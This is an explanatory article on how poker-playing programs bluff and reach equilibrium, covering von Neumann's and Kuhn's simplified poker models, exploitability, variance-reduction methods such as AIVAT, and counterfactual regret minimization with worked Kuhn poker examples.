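# How game-playing AI learned to bluff, model opponents and exploit them: poker and other games of hidden information

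## How does a game with hidden information differ from chess?

Alan Turing and Claude Shannon both described chess programs around 1950, and machines have since overtaken the best humans at checkers, chess and Go. These are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole board. Poker is a game of imperfect information, in which some players know things that others do not, such as their own cards. Stratego and Diplomacy are also games of imperfect information. In Stratego, a board game, neither side sees the ranks of the other's pieces, and in Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders all at once. Programs for these games do things that chess programs don't need to do. They bluff, which in poker means betting with a weak hand so that better hands will fold. They randomise their play so that an opponent cannot predict it. A few also model a particular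 opponent and exploit that opponent's mistakes.

Poker has been the main testing ground for this work, and its link with game theory predates the computer. The mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann wanted to explain why bluffing is rational when they laid the foundations of game theory, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) recount in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. Von Neumann thought games without hidden information were a poor model of life, because life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

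Hidden information makes a game harder than its size suggests. The smallest form of poker that people play competitively has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers. Yet a poker program first won a meaningful match against professionals 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first won against the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Bowling and colleagues attribute the slow progress to hidden information rather than a lack of effort, since poker research was already more than 40 years old at the time.

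### The rules of Texas hold'em

Most of the research uses Texas hold'em, often in its two-player or "heads-up" form. Before the deal, one player puts in a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards are dealt face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step. A player who faces a bet can fold, giving up the hand and all the chips already in the pot; call, matching the bet; or raise, matching it and adding more. A player who faces no bet can check (pass) or bet. If one player folds, the other takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the hand ends in a showdown, won by the best five-card hand made from a player's private cards and the shared cards. Limit hold'em fixes the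 size and number of bets, while no-limit hold'em lets a player bet up to a whole stack of chips.

### Why a poker decision cannot stand alone

A chess player can work out the best move in a half-finished game from the board, without knowing what either side was planning or would have done in another opening. Each position has a value of its own (a win, a draw or a loss under best play), and a chess program finds good moves by looking ahead and estimating the values of the positions it could reach.

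A poker player does not know which position the game is in. In Kuhn poker, a teaching game with three cards and a single bet, a player who holds the queen knows only that the opponent holds the jack or the king. These two positions form an information set, which is the set of all positions that a player cannot tell apart at a given decision. The player therefore has to act the same way in both.

Suppose the opponent bets. Calling with the queen wins against the jack and loses against the king, so whether to call depends on how often the opponent bets with each of those cards. In full poker, it depends on the opponent's range, the probability distribution over the hands the opponent could hold, given the actions so far. But a sensible opponent decides what to bet based on how likely a call is, which depends on the caller's own range. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues,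 2017), a paper on one of the first programs to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, this circular dependence is why players cannot reason about a poker situation in isolation. Players cannot consider each of their own hands in isolation either. A large bet with a very strong hand earns little if the player never makes that bet with anything weaker, because an observant opponent will fold.

In a game with hidden information, the best move can depend on parts of the game that never come up in play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin or play on. Selling earns the owner $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 on average if it landed tails. If the owner plays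 on, the other player guesses which side came up. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

Taken alone, the guessing stage looks perfectly symmetrical, and an even split between heads and tails seems the natural answer. The payoffs show otherwise:

| How the guesser plays | The owner's best reply | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Sell heads, play tails | $0.75 |
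| Always tails | Play heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
| Heads half the time | Sell heads, play tails | $0.25 |
| Heads a quarter of the time | Selling and playing pay the same | $0 |

The guesser should pick heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails sells for more than heads, the guessing stage stays the same, but the guesser should now pick heads three quarters of the time. The right choice depends on what the owner could have earned by selling, even though the guesser only acts when the owner has not sold.

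### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Because decisions depend on one another in this way, it makes sense to study whole strategies rather than single moves. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action at every information set. A mixed strategy randomises, as the guesser's does in Coin Toss. A strategy for heads-up limit hold'em must cover about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and one for the no-limit game must cover more than 10¹⁶⁰.

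The symbols σ₁ and σ₂ denote two players' strategies, and u₁(σ₁, σ₂) is the first player's average winnings when they use those strategies against each other. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

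Heads-up poker, ignoring any fee to the house, is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same average result, called the value of the game. The value need not be zero. Bowling and colleagues calculated that in heads-up limit hold'em, when both sides play perfectly, the dealer wins on average between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand because of the order in which the players act.

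A player who uses an equilibrium strategy here does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*). Suppose the first player uses an equilibrium strategy σ₁\* and the value of the game is v. The second player's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to σ₁\*, so no other strategy can push the first player's average below v. If the players then swap seats, the same argument limits the equilibrium player's average loss to v, so that player at least breaks even across the two seats.

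A good chess player cautiously plans for the worst case. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, compares a move that wins a pawn against every reply with a move that wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses the queen to one. Worst-case planning favours the move that wins the pawn. In two-player zero-sum games, planning for the worst case is equivalent to playing an equilibrium. This equivalence fails when there are more than two players or when the players' interests partly coincide.

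Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent would win from the strategy beyond the value of the game:

exploitability(σ₁) = u₁(σ₁\*, σ₂\*) − u₁(σ₁, BR(σ₁))

Here the starred strategies form an equilibrium, and BR(σ₁) is the opponent's best response to σ₁. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Exploitability is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability of always choosing rock is 0 − (−1) = 1. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each, the same opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability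 is 0.25.

Against an opponent who always chooses rock, the equilibrium player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, for an average of zero. Its strategy cannot lose on average, but it also gains nothing on average from an opponent this easy to beat. Always playing paper would win every round, but it would raise the player's own exploitability from 0 to 1, because an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every round.

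Chess-style search goes wrong in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player picks in secret, the second player picks afterwards, and a program choosing for the first player looks one move ahead. If the program assumes that the second player will choose each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero, so always picking rock looks as good as any other strategy. Those values are correct only if the first player's choice is unpredictable. In games with hidden information, the value of a later position depends on the strategy used to reach it.

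Equilibrium play is more profitable in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because many poker moves lose money even against an opponent who never adapts. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error: choosing an action that equilibrium play would never choose and that loses money against a perfect opponent, and choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies. An equilibrium strategy profits from the first kind without adapting to the opponent. Frequency errors alone lose nothing against it, and they are the only errors possible in rock-paper-scissors.

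Many of a strategy's flaws can therefore go unnoticed in a match, so a close result against a strong opponent is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Bowling and colleagues tested older limit hold'em programs against Cepheus, their own near-perfect one. The 2008 version of Polaris lost to Cepheus by about 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but a best response, the strategy that wins the most against Polaris, would have beaten it by about 235 thousandths per hand.

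### Measuring skill through luck

Players usually state their winnings in big blinds per 100 hands (bb per 100). Researchers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand), and 1 bb per 100 equals 10 mbb per hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, the average of the two blinds. According to Provost and colleagues, strong professionals win around 5 bb per 100, or 50 mbb per hand.

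Luck obscures an edge of that size. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds (bb) per hand in simulated no-limit matches. With that much noise, estimating a win rate to within 5 bb per 100 hands at 95% confidence takes roughly 260,000 hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program named Claudico. They won by more than 9 bb per 100, a huge margin by poker standards, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

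One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal every hand twice. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) gives an example from the annual computer competition. Alice has the ace and king of spades, and Bob has the two and seven of hearts. They then play the same deck with the seats reversed, so Bob gets the ace and king. Alice's score is how much more she won than Bob did in the same position, averaged over both seats. In tests on poker, *Seeding for Success* (2025) found that swapping seats this way cut the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113, on a scale where pure chance gives 0.250. Programs can replay a deal without remembering it, but people can't, so duplicate matches against humans need two human players in separate rooms, with the cards reversed.

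Duplicate play is still used. In *Game Arena*, a platform where general language models compete, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) run each sequence of 100 hands twice, with the players swapping seats and cards between runs. They note that some luck remains, because the players act differently the second time and so the hands diverge.

AIVAT, the method that gives Burch and colleagues' paper its name, removes more of the luck by calculation. It needs a rough estimate of what each situation is worth and the exact probabilities with which at least one player, normally the program, chooses its actions. The calculation has three parts:

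- **Cards.** Each time a card appears, AIVAT takes the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come and subtracts the estimated value after the card that did come. If the average was 1 big blind and the actual card made the position worth 4, the correction is −3, which takes the good fortune back out of the score.
- **The program's own random choices.** A bluff that happens to come at a bad moment is also bad luck, and the same subtraction corrects for it.
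- **The program's private cards.** The opponent cannot see them, so the opponent would have acted identically had they been different. AIVAT therefore averages over every hand that the program could have held, weighting each by how likely the program was to play it in the same way.

The corrections average out to zero over everything that could have happened, so the adjusted score is unbiased. Over many hands it converges to the true win rate even when the estimated values are poor, though poor estimates remove less of the noise. Because the score is unbiased, players also cannot improve it by adapting their play to the measuring method.

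In no-limit hold'em, the method cut the standard deviation per hand from about 13 big blinds to about 4. The number of hands needed falls with the square of that ratio, to roughly a tenth, so the 260,000 hands above become about 25,000. Burch and colleagues achieved this reduction with quite crude value estimates. In Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, they had almost exact values for two identical players, and the method removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using the strategy of just one player.

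The correction can change who appears to have won. When the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, it finished 70 mbb per hand behind in chips, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, it was 48 mbb per hand ahead, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but use the same hands to demonstrate a weakness in the method. By choosing the estimated values after seeing the results, they could make every player at the table appear to have won, or every player appear to have lost, with overwhelming statistical confidence. Fixing the estimates before the match prevents this, and they know of no published result that failed to do so. The method also helps outsiders less than it helps a program's developers. Without access to the probabilities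 behind Pluribus's choices, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards, and their lowest standard error was 74.

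## Why does a rational player bluff?

Von Neumann showed that a player has reason to bluff even against an opponent who shows no emotion and makes no mistakes, although many people think of bluffing as a matter of nerve and reading faces. He presented the theorem behind this result in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. In *A Beautiful Math*, Siegfried (2006) summarizes the result as advice that poker players sometimes need to bluff.

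Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, reconstructs the argument. Two players each choose a complete plan for the game without seeing the other's choice, and g(x, y) is what the first player wins when the plans are x and y. By choosing the plan with the best worst case, the first player can guarantee at least max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> g(x, y). The second player can hold the first to at most min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> g(x, y). In rock-paper-scissors these two amounts are −1 and 1, because a player who knows the other's plan always wins. Von Neumann closed the gap by letting the players choose probabilities instead of plans. If they use the probabilities ξ and η, the first player's average winnings are h(ξ, η), and

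max<sub>ξ</sub> min<sub>η</sub> h(ξ, η) = min<sub>η</sub> max<sub>ξ</sub> h(ξ, η).

Each player could announce the best probabilities in advance without losing anything. This also settles a problem that had troubled the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in which Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty endlessly try to anticipate each other's reasoning.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A player may want to seem strong when weak, so that the opponent folds, or weak when strong, so that the opponent calls. Bluffing serves the second aim indirectly. An observant opponent who has seen a player bluff occasionally has a reason to call that player's strong hands, so even a failed bluff can help the player win money later.

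### Which hands to bluff with

The 1944 book includes a simplified poker game, which Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* solves by a shorter method. Each player puts one unit into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1. The first player can check or bet a fixed amount. After a check, the player with the higher number wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold or call.

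If the bet equals the pot, the first player should bet with numbers above 7/9 or below 1/9, and check with everything in between. The second player should call with numbers above 5/9. The first player then wins 1/9 of a unit per game on average, and no other fixed bet size earns more.

The first player bluffs with the worst hands because betting them gives up the least. A hand of 0.4 wins by checking whenever the opponent's hand is lower, and betting gives up that chance, but a hand of 0.05 almost never wins by checking. Borel's version of the game has no checking, so a player who does not bet must fold. In that version, the best bluffing hands are the strongest of those too weak to bet except as a bluff, because they can still win if the opponent mistakenly calls with a weaker one.

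The pattern also appears when the number of possible hands is finite. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) looks for similar solutions in such games. With seven cards numbered 1 to 7 and a pot-sized bet, the first player can play perfectly by betting with the 1, the 6 and the 7, although the 1 loses every time the opponent calls.

In these solutions, the first player's card determines whether to bluff, so the only randomness comes from the deal. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that von Neumann's solution no longer works if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's solution to that game, the first player bluffs at random with low hands.

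### How often to bluff

Five-card stud is a form of poker in which most cards lie face up. Suppose one player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 and has one hidden card, while the opponent shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a hidden 4 or 9, which completes a straight, and loses with anything else. Ferguson and Ferguson use this example in *The Endgame in Poker* to introduce a model of the last round of betting, in which the bettor holds either the best hand or nothing.

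Let P be the pot and B the bet, and let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins P + B from a bluff and loses B to a strong hand, while folding wins and loses nothing more. Calling and folding are equally good when

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B = 0, which gives x = B/(P + 2B).

If the bettor bluffs more often than this, the opponent should always call. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold.

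Now let c be the probability that the opponent calls. A bettor with nothing wins P if the opponent folds and loses B if the opponent calls, while checking wins nothing. Bluffing and checking are equally good when

(1 − c)P − cB = 0, which gives c = P/(P + B).

| Size of bet | Share of bets that should be bluffs | How often the opponent should call |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
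| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

A larger bet gives the opponent worse odds, so the bettor can include more bluffs. In von Neumann's game, where the bet is the size of the pot, the first player bluffs with the lowest ninth of hands and bets the highest two ninths, so a third of the bets are bluffs, which matches the formula.

The share of weak hands a player should bluff with depends on how often the player has a strong hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a pot-sized bet by a player who has the best hand a quarter of the time. This player should bluff with one weak hand in six. Out of 24 hands, that means betting all 6 strong hands and 3 of the 18 weak ones. If the player had the best hand at least two thirds of the time, the player should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold.

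To see what mistakes cost, suppose the pot is 100 chips, the bet is 100 chips and the bettor has the best hand a quarter of the time. The table shows the bettor's average gain per hand, in chips, counting the chips already in the pot as belonging to neither player.

| What the bettor does with weak hands | Opponent always folds | Opponent calls half the time | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
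| Never bluffs | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Bluffs one time in six | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always bluffs | 100 | 37.5 | −25 |

A bettor who bluffs one time in six gains 37.5 chips whatever the opponent does. If the bettor never bluffs, an opponent who notices can fold every time and cut the gain to 25. If the bettor always bluffs, the opponent can call every time and make the bettor lose 25. The opponent's safe choice is to call half the time. An opponent who always calls lets a bettor who never bluffs gain 50, and one who always folds lets a bettor who always bluffs gain 100. These errors are all in how often a player bluffs or calls, so an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy gains nothing extra from them.

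Against an opponent who calls half the time, a bluff earns nothing on average, the same as checking. At equilibrium, all of the bettor's profit comes from strong hands, which earn more because the opponent sometimes calls. So in this game, von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive explains the value of bluffing.

A half-pot bet would earn the bettor only 33.3 chips per hand. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished result by the game theorist Cutler that the bettor should always bet the maximum in this model. Betting large with strong hands and small with weak ones would reveal the hand's strength to the opponent.

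With two rounds of pot-sized betting, the bettor should bluff more often in the first round. A player who has the best hand a quarter of the time should bluff with 5 out of every 12 weak hands in that round and, if the opponent calls, bluff again two times in five. The opponent should still call half the time in each round.

Ferguson and Ferguson point out that in real poker the two players would rarely agree on how likely the bettor is to be strong, that the opponent's own cards affect the estimate, and that nervous habits can reveal a hand. People also bluff and call at the wrong frequencies. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), thirty pairs of volunteers played three small poker games. Players with private information bluffed too rarely, and their opponents called too often. Bluffing less is a sensible response to opponents who call too often, but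 calling often against players who rarely bluff loses money.

### Kuhn's three-card game

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn solved a game in which both players can bluff. He argued that the amount of calculation was the only real obstacle to analyzing poker mathematically, contrary to the common belief that bluffing made this impossible.

The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one unit into the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one unit. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet one unit. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. The higher card wins any showdown.

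Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. Betting with the queen also achieves nothing, since the jack will fold and the king will call. The remaining choices require randomising. The first player can pick any number α from 0 to 1/3, and each choice gives an equilibrium:

| Card | First player's opening move | First player's reply to a bet after checking | Second player's move after a check | Second player's reply to a bet |
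|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability α | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 | Fold |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability α + 1/3 | Check | Call with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bet with probability 3α | Call | Bet | Call |

The first player can therefore play perfectly without ever bluffing, by setting α to 0 and checking every hand. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy and must bluff with the jack a third of the time.

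The numbers follow from the bet-size formulas. Each bet is half the pot, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs, and a bluff should be called two thirds of the time. The first player bets the king three times as often as the jack, and the second player always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time, so a quarter of each player's bets are bluffs. If the first player bets the jack, the second player holds the king half the time and always calls, and holds the queen half the time and calls a third of the time, which makes two thirds in total.

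The value of the game is easiest to calculate when the first player always checks. All six deals are equally likely:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per game on average. Kuhn suggested that the disadvantage comes from having to act first, although in von Neumann's game the first player comes out ahead. The second player's advantage depends on bluffing. If the second player never bluffed, the first player could check every hand, fold the queen to any bet and break even.

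Bluffing also depends on the size of the bet. When Kuhn made the bet twice the ante, the game had a solution in which neither player bluffs, and the value of the game was zero. Such a bet equals the pot, so a bluff loses money on average unless the opponent folds at least half the time. A player with the jack faces the king half the time, and an opponent with the king never folds, so a bluff can at best break even.

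The game remains a standard test for programs, including those that learn to bluff by playing against themselves, because its exact solution is known. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) used it to test a program that exploits weak opponents.

### Is an equilibrium bluff deception?

Deceiving someone, on the usual philosophical definition, means intentionally causing a false belief, and a bluff seems to fit. In the 100-chip example, the opponent at first gives the bettor a 25% chance of holding the best hand. A bet raises that estimate to two thirds, because two thirds of the bettor's bets are made with strong hands. If the bettor has nothing, the bet has moved the opponent's estimate away from the truth, and the bettor wins the pot if the opponent folds because of it. *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophical paper on the ethics of bluffing, treats bluffing as a type of deception,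 though one that poker permits and sometimes requires.

However, the opponent's estimate of two thirds is correct given what they can see. An opponent who knew the bettor's exact strategy would make the same estimate, and would do no better by always calling or always folding. A player who bets also makes no claim about the cards, whereas players in games with negotiation can lie in words. The rules allow a player to bet with any hand, and everyone at the table knows it. Cheating is different because the victims do not know what game they are really playing. Ferguson and Ferguson mention a California casino where someone spied on players' cards through a hole in the ceiling.

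Both arguments are sound, but they concern different beliefs. An equilibrium bluff misleads the opponent about one hand, even if the opponent has no false beliefs about how the player behaves in general. It therefore counts as deception if misleading someone in a single case is enough. The case for calling a bluff deception is stronger when a player bluffs more than the equilibrium rate because the opponent wrongly expects few bluffs, since the player then profits from a mistake about the strategy itself. When the player is a program, it is also unclear whether it intends to deceive, since it can bluff by drawing an action from a table of probabilities without representing what the opponent believes.

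Whether a bluff is deception and whether it is wrong are separate questions. The writer László Mérő drew on game theory and Kant's ethics to argue that bluffing is also permissible in everyday life. *The Moral Poker Face* rejects the argument for two reasons. Unlike poker players, people in everyday situations often do not know that bluffing is part of the game. Even if they did, the strategies that Mérő's argument would permit might not form an equilibrium.

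## How does a program learn to bluff by playing itself?

Kuhn solved three-card poker by hand, but listing and comparing complete plans soon becomes impossible as games grow. Leduc hold'em, the toy game with six cards, has only 288 information sets, yet a player has more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose one action at each of them. Later methods based on linear programming avoided listing every plan, but their memory use grew with the square of the number of information sets.

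Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced a less computationally demanding method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). A program using CFR starts by playing at random against a copy of itself. After each round, or iteration, it shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better so far. The memory it needs grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2019 that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some form of CFR.

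### Regret matching

Regret here means how much more a player would have won with a different action, given what the opponent did. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. A player who chooses rock against paper loses $1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won $1, so the regret is $1 for not playing paper and $2 for not playing scissors.

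Always switching to scissors, the action with the most regret, would make the player predictable. Regret matching, a rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. The player now picks paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. Suppose the player picks scissors and the opponent picks rock. This round adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper, so the totals are 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

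### From one decision to a whole game

CFR runs regret matching separately at every information set. The value of a poker decision depends on how the opponent plays, so CFR calculates it against the opponent's current strategy, which is available because the program plays both sides.

The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ<sub>h</sub> π<sub>−i</sub>(h) × u(h, a).

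The sum runs over the positions h in the information set. The term u(h, a) is the player's average result from taking action a in position h if everyone then follows the current strategies. The weight π<sub>−i</sub>(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to h, assuming the player deliberately steers towards this decision. The program can therefore keep learning about a position that its current strategy avoids.

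In each iteration, the regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the value of the current strategy at that information set:

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − Σ<sub>b</sub> σ(I, b) v(I, b),

where σ(I, b) is the current probability of action b. The program adds this to a running total R(I, a). Writing R⁺ for the total with negative values replaced by zero, the next strategy is

σ<sub>next</sub>(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ<sub>b</sub> R⁺(I, b).

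If no action has positive regret, the program chooses each available action with equal probability. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so the program can keep the overall regret low by reducing the regret at each information set separately.

### Learning to bluff in Kuhn poker

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the jack and the first player has just checked. At the start of training, both players choose each of their two options half the time. Checking leads to a showdown that the jack always loses, so it is worth −1. If the second player bets, the first player folds half the time, which wins the second player 1, and calls half the time, which loses 2, so betting is worth −0.5 on average.

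The current strategy bets and checks equally often and is worth −0.75, so betting has a regret of +0.25 and checking −0.25. Only betting has positive regret, so the program bluffs with every jack in the second iteration. Bluffing is better at this point only because the opponent plays randomly and so folds far too often, even with the king.

The table follows the calculation when each iteration covers all six deals and updates both players together.

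| Iteration | How often the jack bluffs | How often the opponent's queen calls | Average bluffing rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.23 |

The opponent learns too. In the first iteration, a bet is as likely to mean a jack as a king. Calling with the queen then breaks even on average, while folding loses 1, so from the second iteration the opponent always calls with the queen. It also always calls with the king, so a bluff now loses 2 instead of 1.

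This doesn't immediately change how the second player plays the jack, because the first player bets every hand in the second iteration, so the second player never faces a check. In the third iteration the first player sometimes checks, the bluff does badly, and regret for checking catches up with regret for betting. By the fifth iteration the second player has stopped bluffing with the jack.

Once the bluffs stop, a player who checks with the queen faces bets only from an opponent holding the king, so calling loses 2 and folding loses only 1. The player with the queen starts folding in iteration 11 and always folds from iteration 12. Bluffing becomes profitable again, and it returns in iteration 16.

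The current strategy keeps swinging between too much bluffing and too little, but the average settles down. *CFR and Poker*, an online textbook chapter, includes a run of 5,000 iterations in which the second player's average strategy bluffed with the jack 34.3% of the time and called a bet with the queen 33.6% of the time. Both rates are close to 1/3, the only equilibrium rate for each play.

### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

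The average of all the strategies CFR produces converges to equilibrium, but the last one may not. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR. An opponent who knew the current regrets could predict the next strategy and exploit it. In the Kuhn example, the program always bluffs with the jack in some iterations and never does in others, and an opponent could exploit either strategy.

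The proof is short. Suppose that after T iterations, each player's average regret is at most ε. Let w be the first player's average result over those iterations, and let σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ be the two average strategies. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than w + ε against the second player's past strategies. Playing against all of those strategies in turn gives the same average result as playing against σ̄₂, so

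max<sub>σ₁</sub> u₁(σ₁, σ̄₂) ≤ w + ε.

In a zero-sum game the second player's average result is −w, so by the same argument

max<sub>σ₂</sub> u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂) ≤ −w + ε.

Adding the two lines cancels w, so the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most 2ε, and both approach zero as regret shrinks. The cancellation requires the players' results to sum to zero, so the argument doesn't apply to games in which both sides can gain. With three or more players, it fails even if the results sum to zero.

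The average must also be weighted. At each information set, the strategy from each iteration counts in proportion to the player's own probability of reaching that set under that strategy.

Zinkevich and colleagues also showed how fast regret must fall. With regret matching at every information set, a player's average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible results, |I| is the number of information sets at which the player acts, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, which gives about 34/√T. After 5,000 iterations, the bound guarantees only that average regret is below 0.48 units, almost half the ante. Guaranteeing 0.01 would take about 11.5 million iterations. CFR usually does much better than this bound.

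### Sampling and faster updates

A full pass through a large poker game takes too long to repeat millions of times, so Monte Carlo CFR covers only part of the game in each iteration. In Brown and Sandholm's version, the program simulates one hand and then, for each of one player's decisions, calculates how the alternatives would have turned out. It can do this because it has the strategies of both sides. Each update is noisier but takes much less computation.

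Zinkevich and colleagues had already sampled the cards in their first experiments. Their largest game had 1.65 × 10¹² states, but each iteration visited only 18,496 of them, and one processor core completed about 750 iterations per second. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its strategy was exploitable by less than 13 mbb per hand in the simplified game it was solving.

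Another way to save time is to give early iterations less weight, because they come from nearly random play. In ordinary CFR, after 100 iterations, the first still makes up 1% of the total. Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm used early in the training of their six-player program Pluribus, multiplies the regrets from iteration t by t. This cuts the first iteration's share to about 0.02%.

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a variant called CFR+. Its most important change is to reset any negative regret total to zero. In the Kuhn example, the total for folding the queen fell to −5 during the first four iterations (leaving out the 1/6 probability that all the deals share), then took six more to become positive. If the total had been held at zero, a player holding the queen could have started folding one iteration after the bluffs stopped.

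CFR+ also goes through the whole game without sampling, updates the players in turn, and gives later strategies more weight in the average. Its worst-case bound on exploitability, like CFR's, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, but CFR+ is much faster in practice. In ten random games with 1,000 actions per player, average exploitability fell to 0.001 after 510 iterations of CFR and 83 of CFR+. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

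Researchers still don't fully understand why updating the players in turn helps so much. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) puts the typical speedup at 10 to 100 times. A common explanation is that the second player benefits from seeing the first player's newest strategy, as if it had a perfect prediction. Li and Huang gave a predictive method the same information in a family of small games, and it still finished 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium than alternating updates did. The predictive method used the information once and then discarded it, while alternating updates add it permanently to the regret totals.

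In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove that two newer variants approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of iterations, in games where each player makes a single choice. Ten times the accuracy then takes about ten times as many iterations, instead of a hundred times as many under the older bound. The latest strategies in both variants also converge to an equilibrium. In tests on 15 games with sequences of decisions, one of the two variants was competitive with the leading solvers.

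### Abstraction and its errors

Even with sampling, the program must store numbers for every information set. Abstraction shrinks the game by treating similar situations as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible private cards into ten equal groups, or buckets, by their chance of winning, with a bonus for hands whose prospects could still change a lot. They split each bucket into ten again each time new shared cards appeared. This reduced limit hold'em from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 5.73 × 10⁷.

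No-limit programs also restrict the bet sizes they consider. Pluribus could bet any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000, but it considered between 1 and 14 sizes at each decision. Brown and Sandholm reason that a $200 bet hardly differs from a $201 bet.

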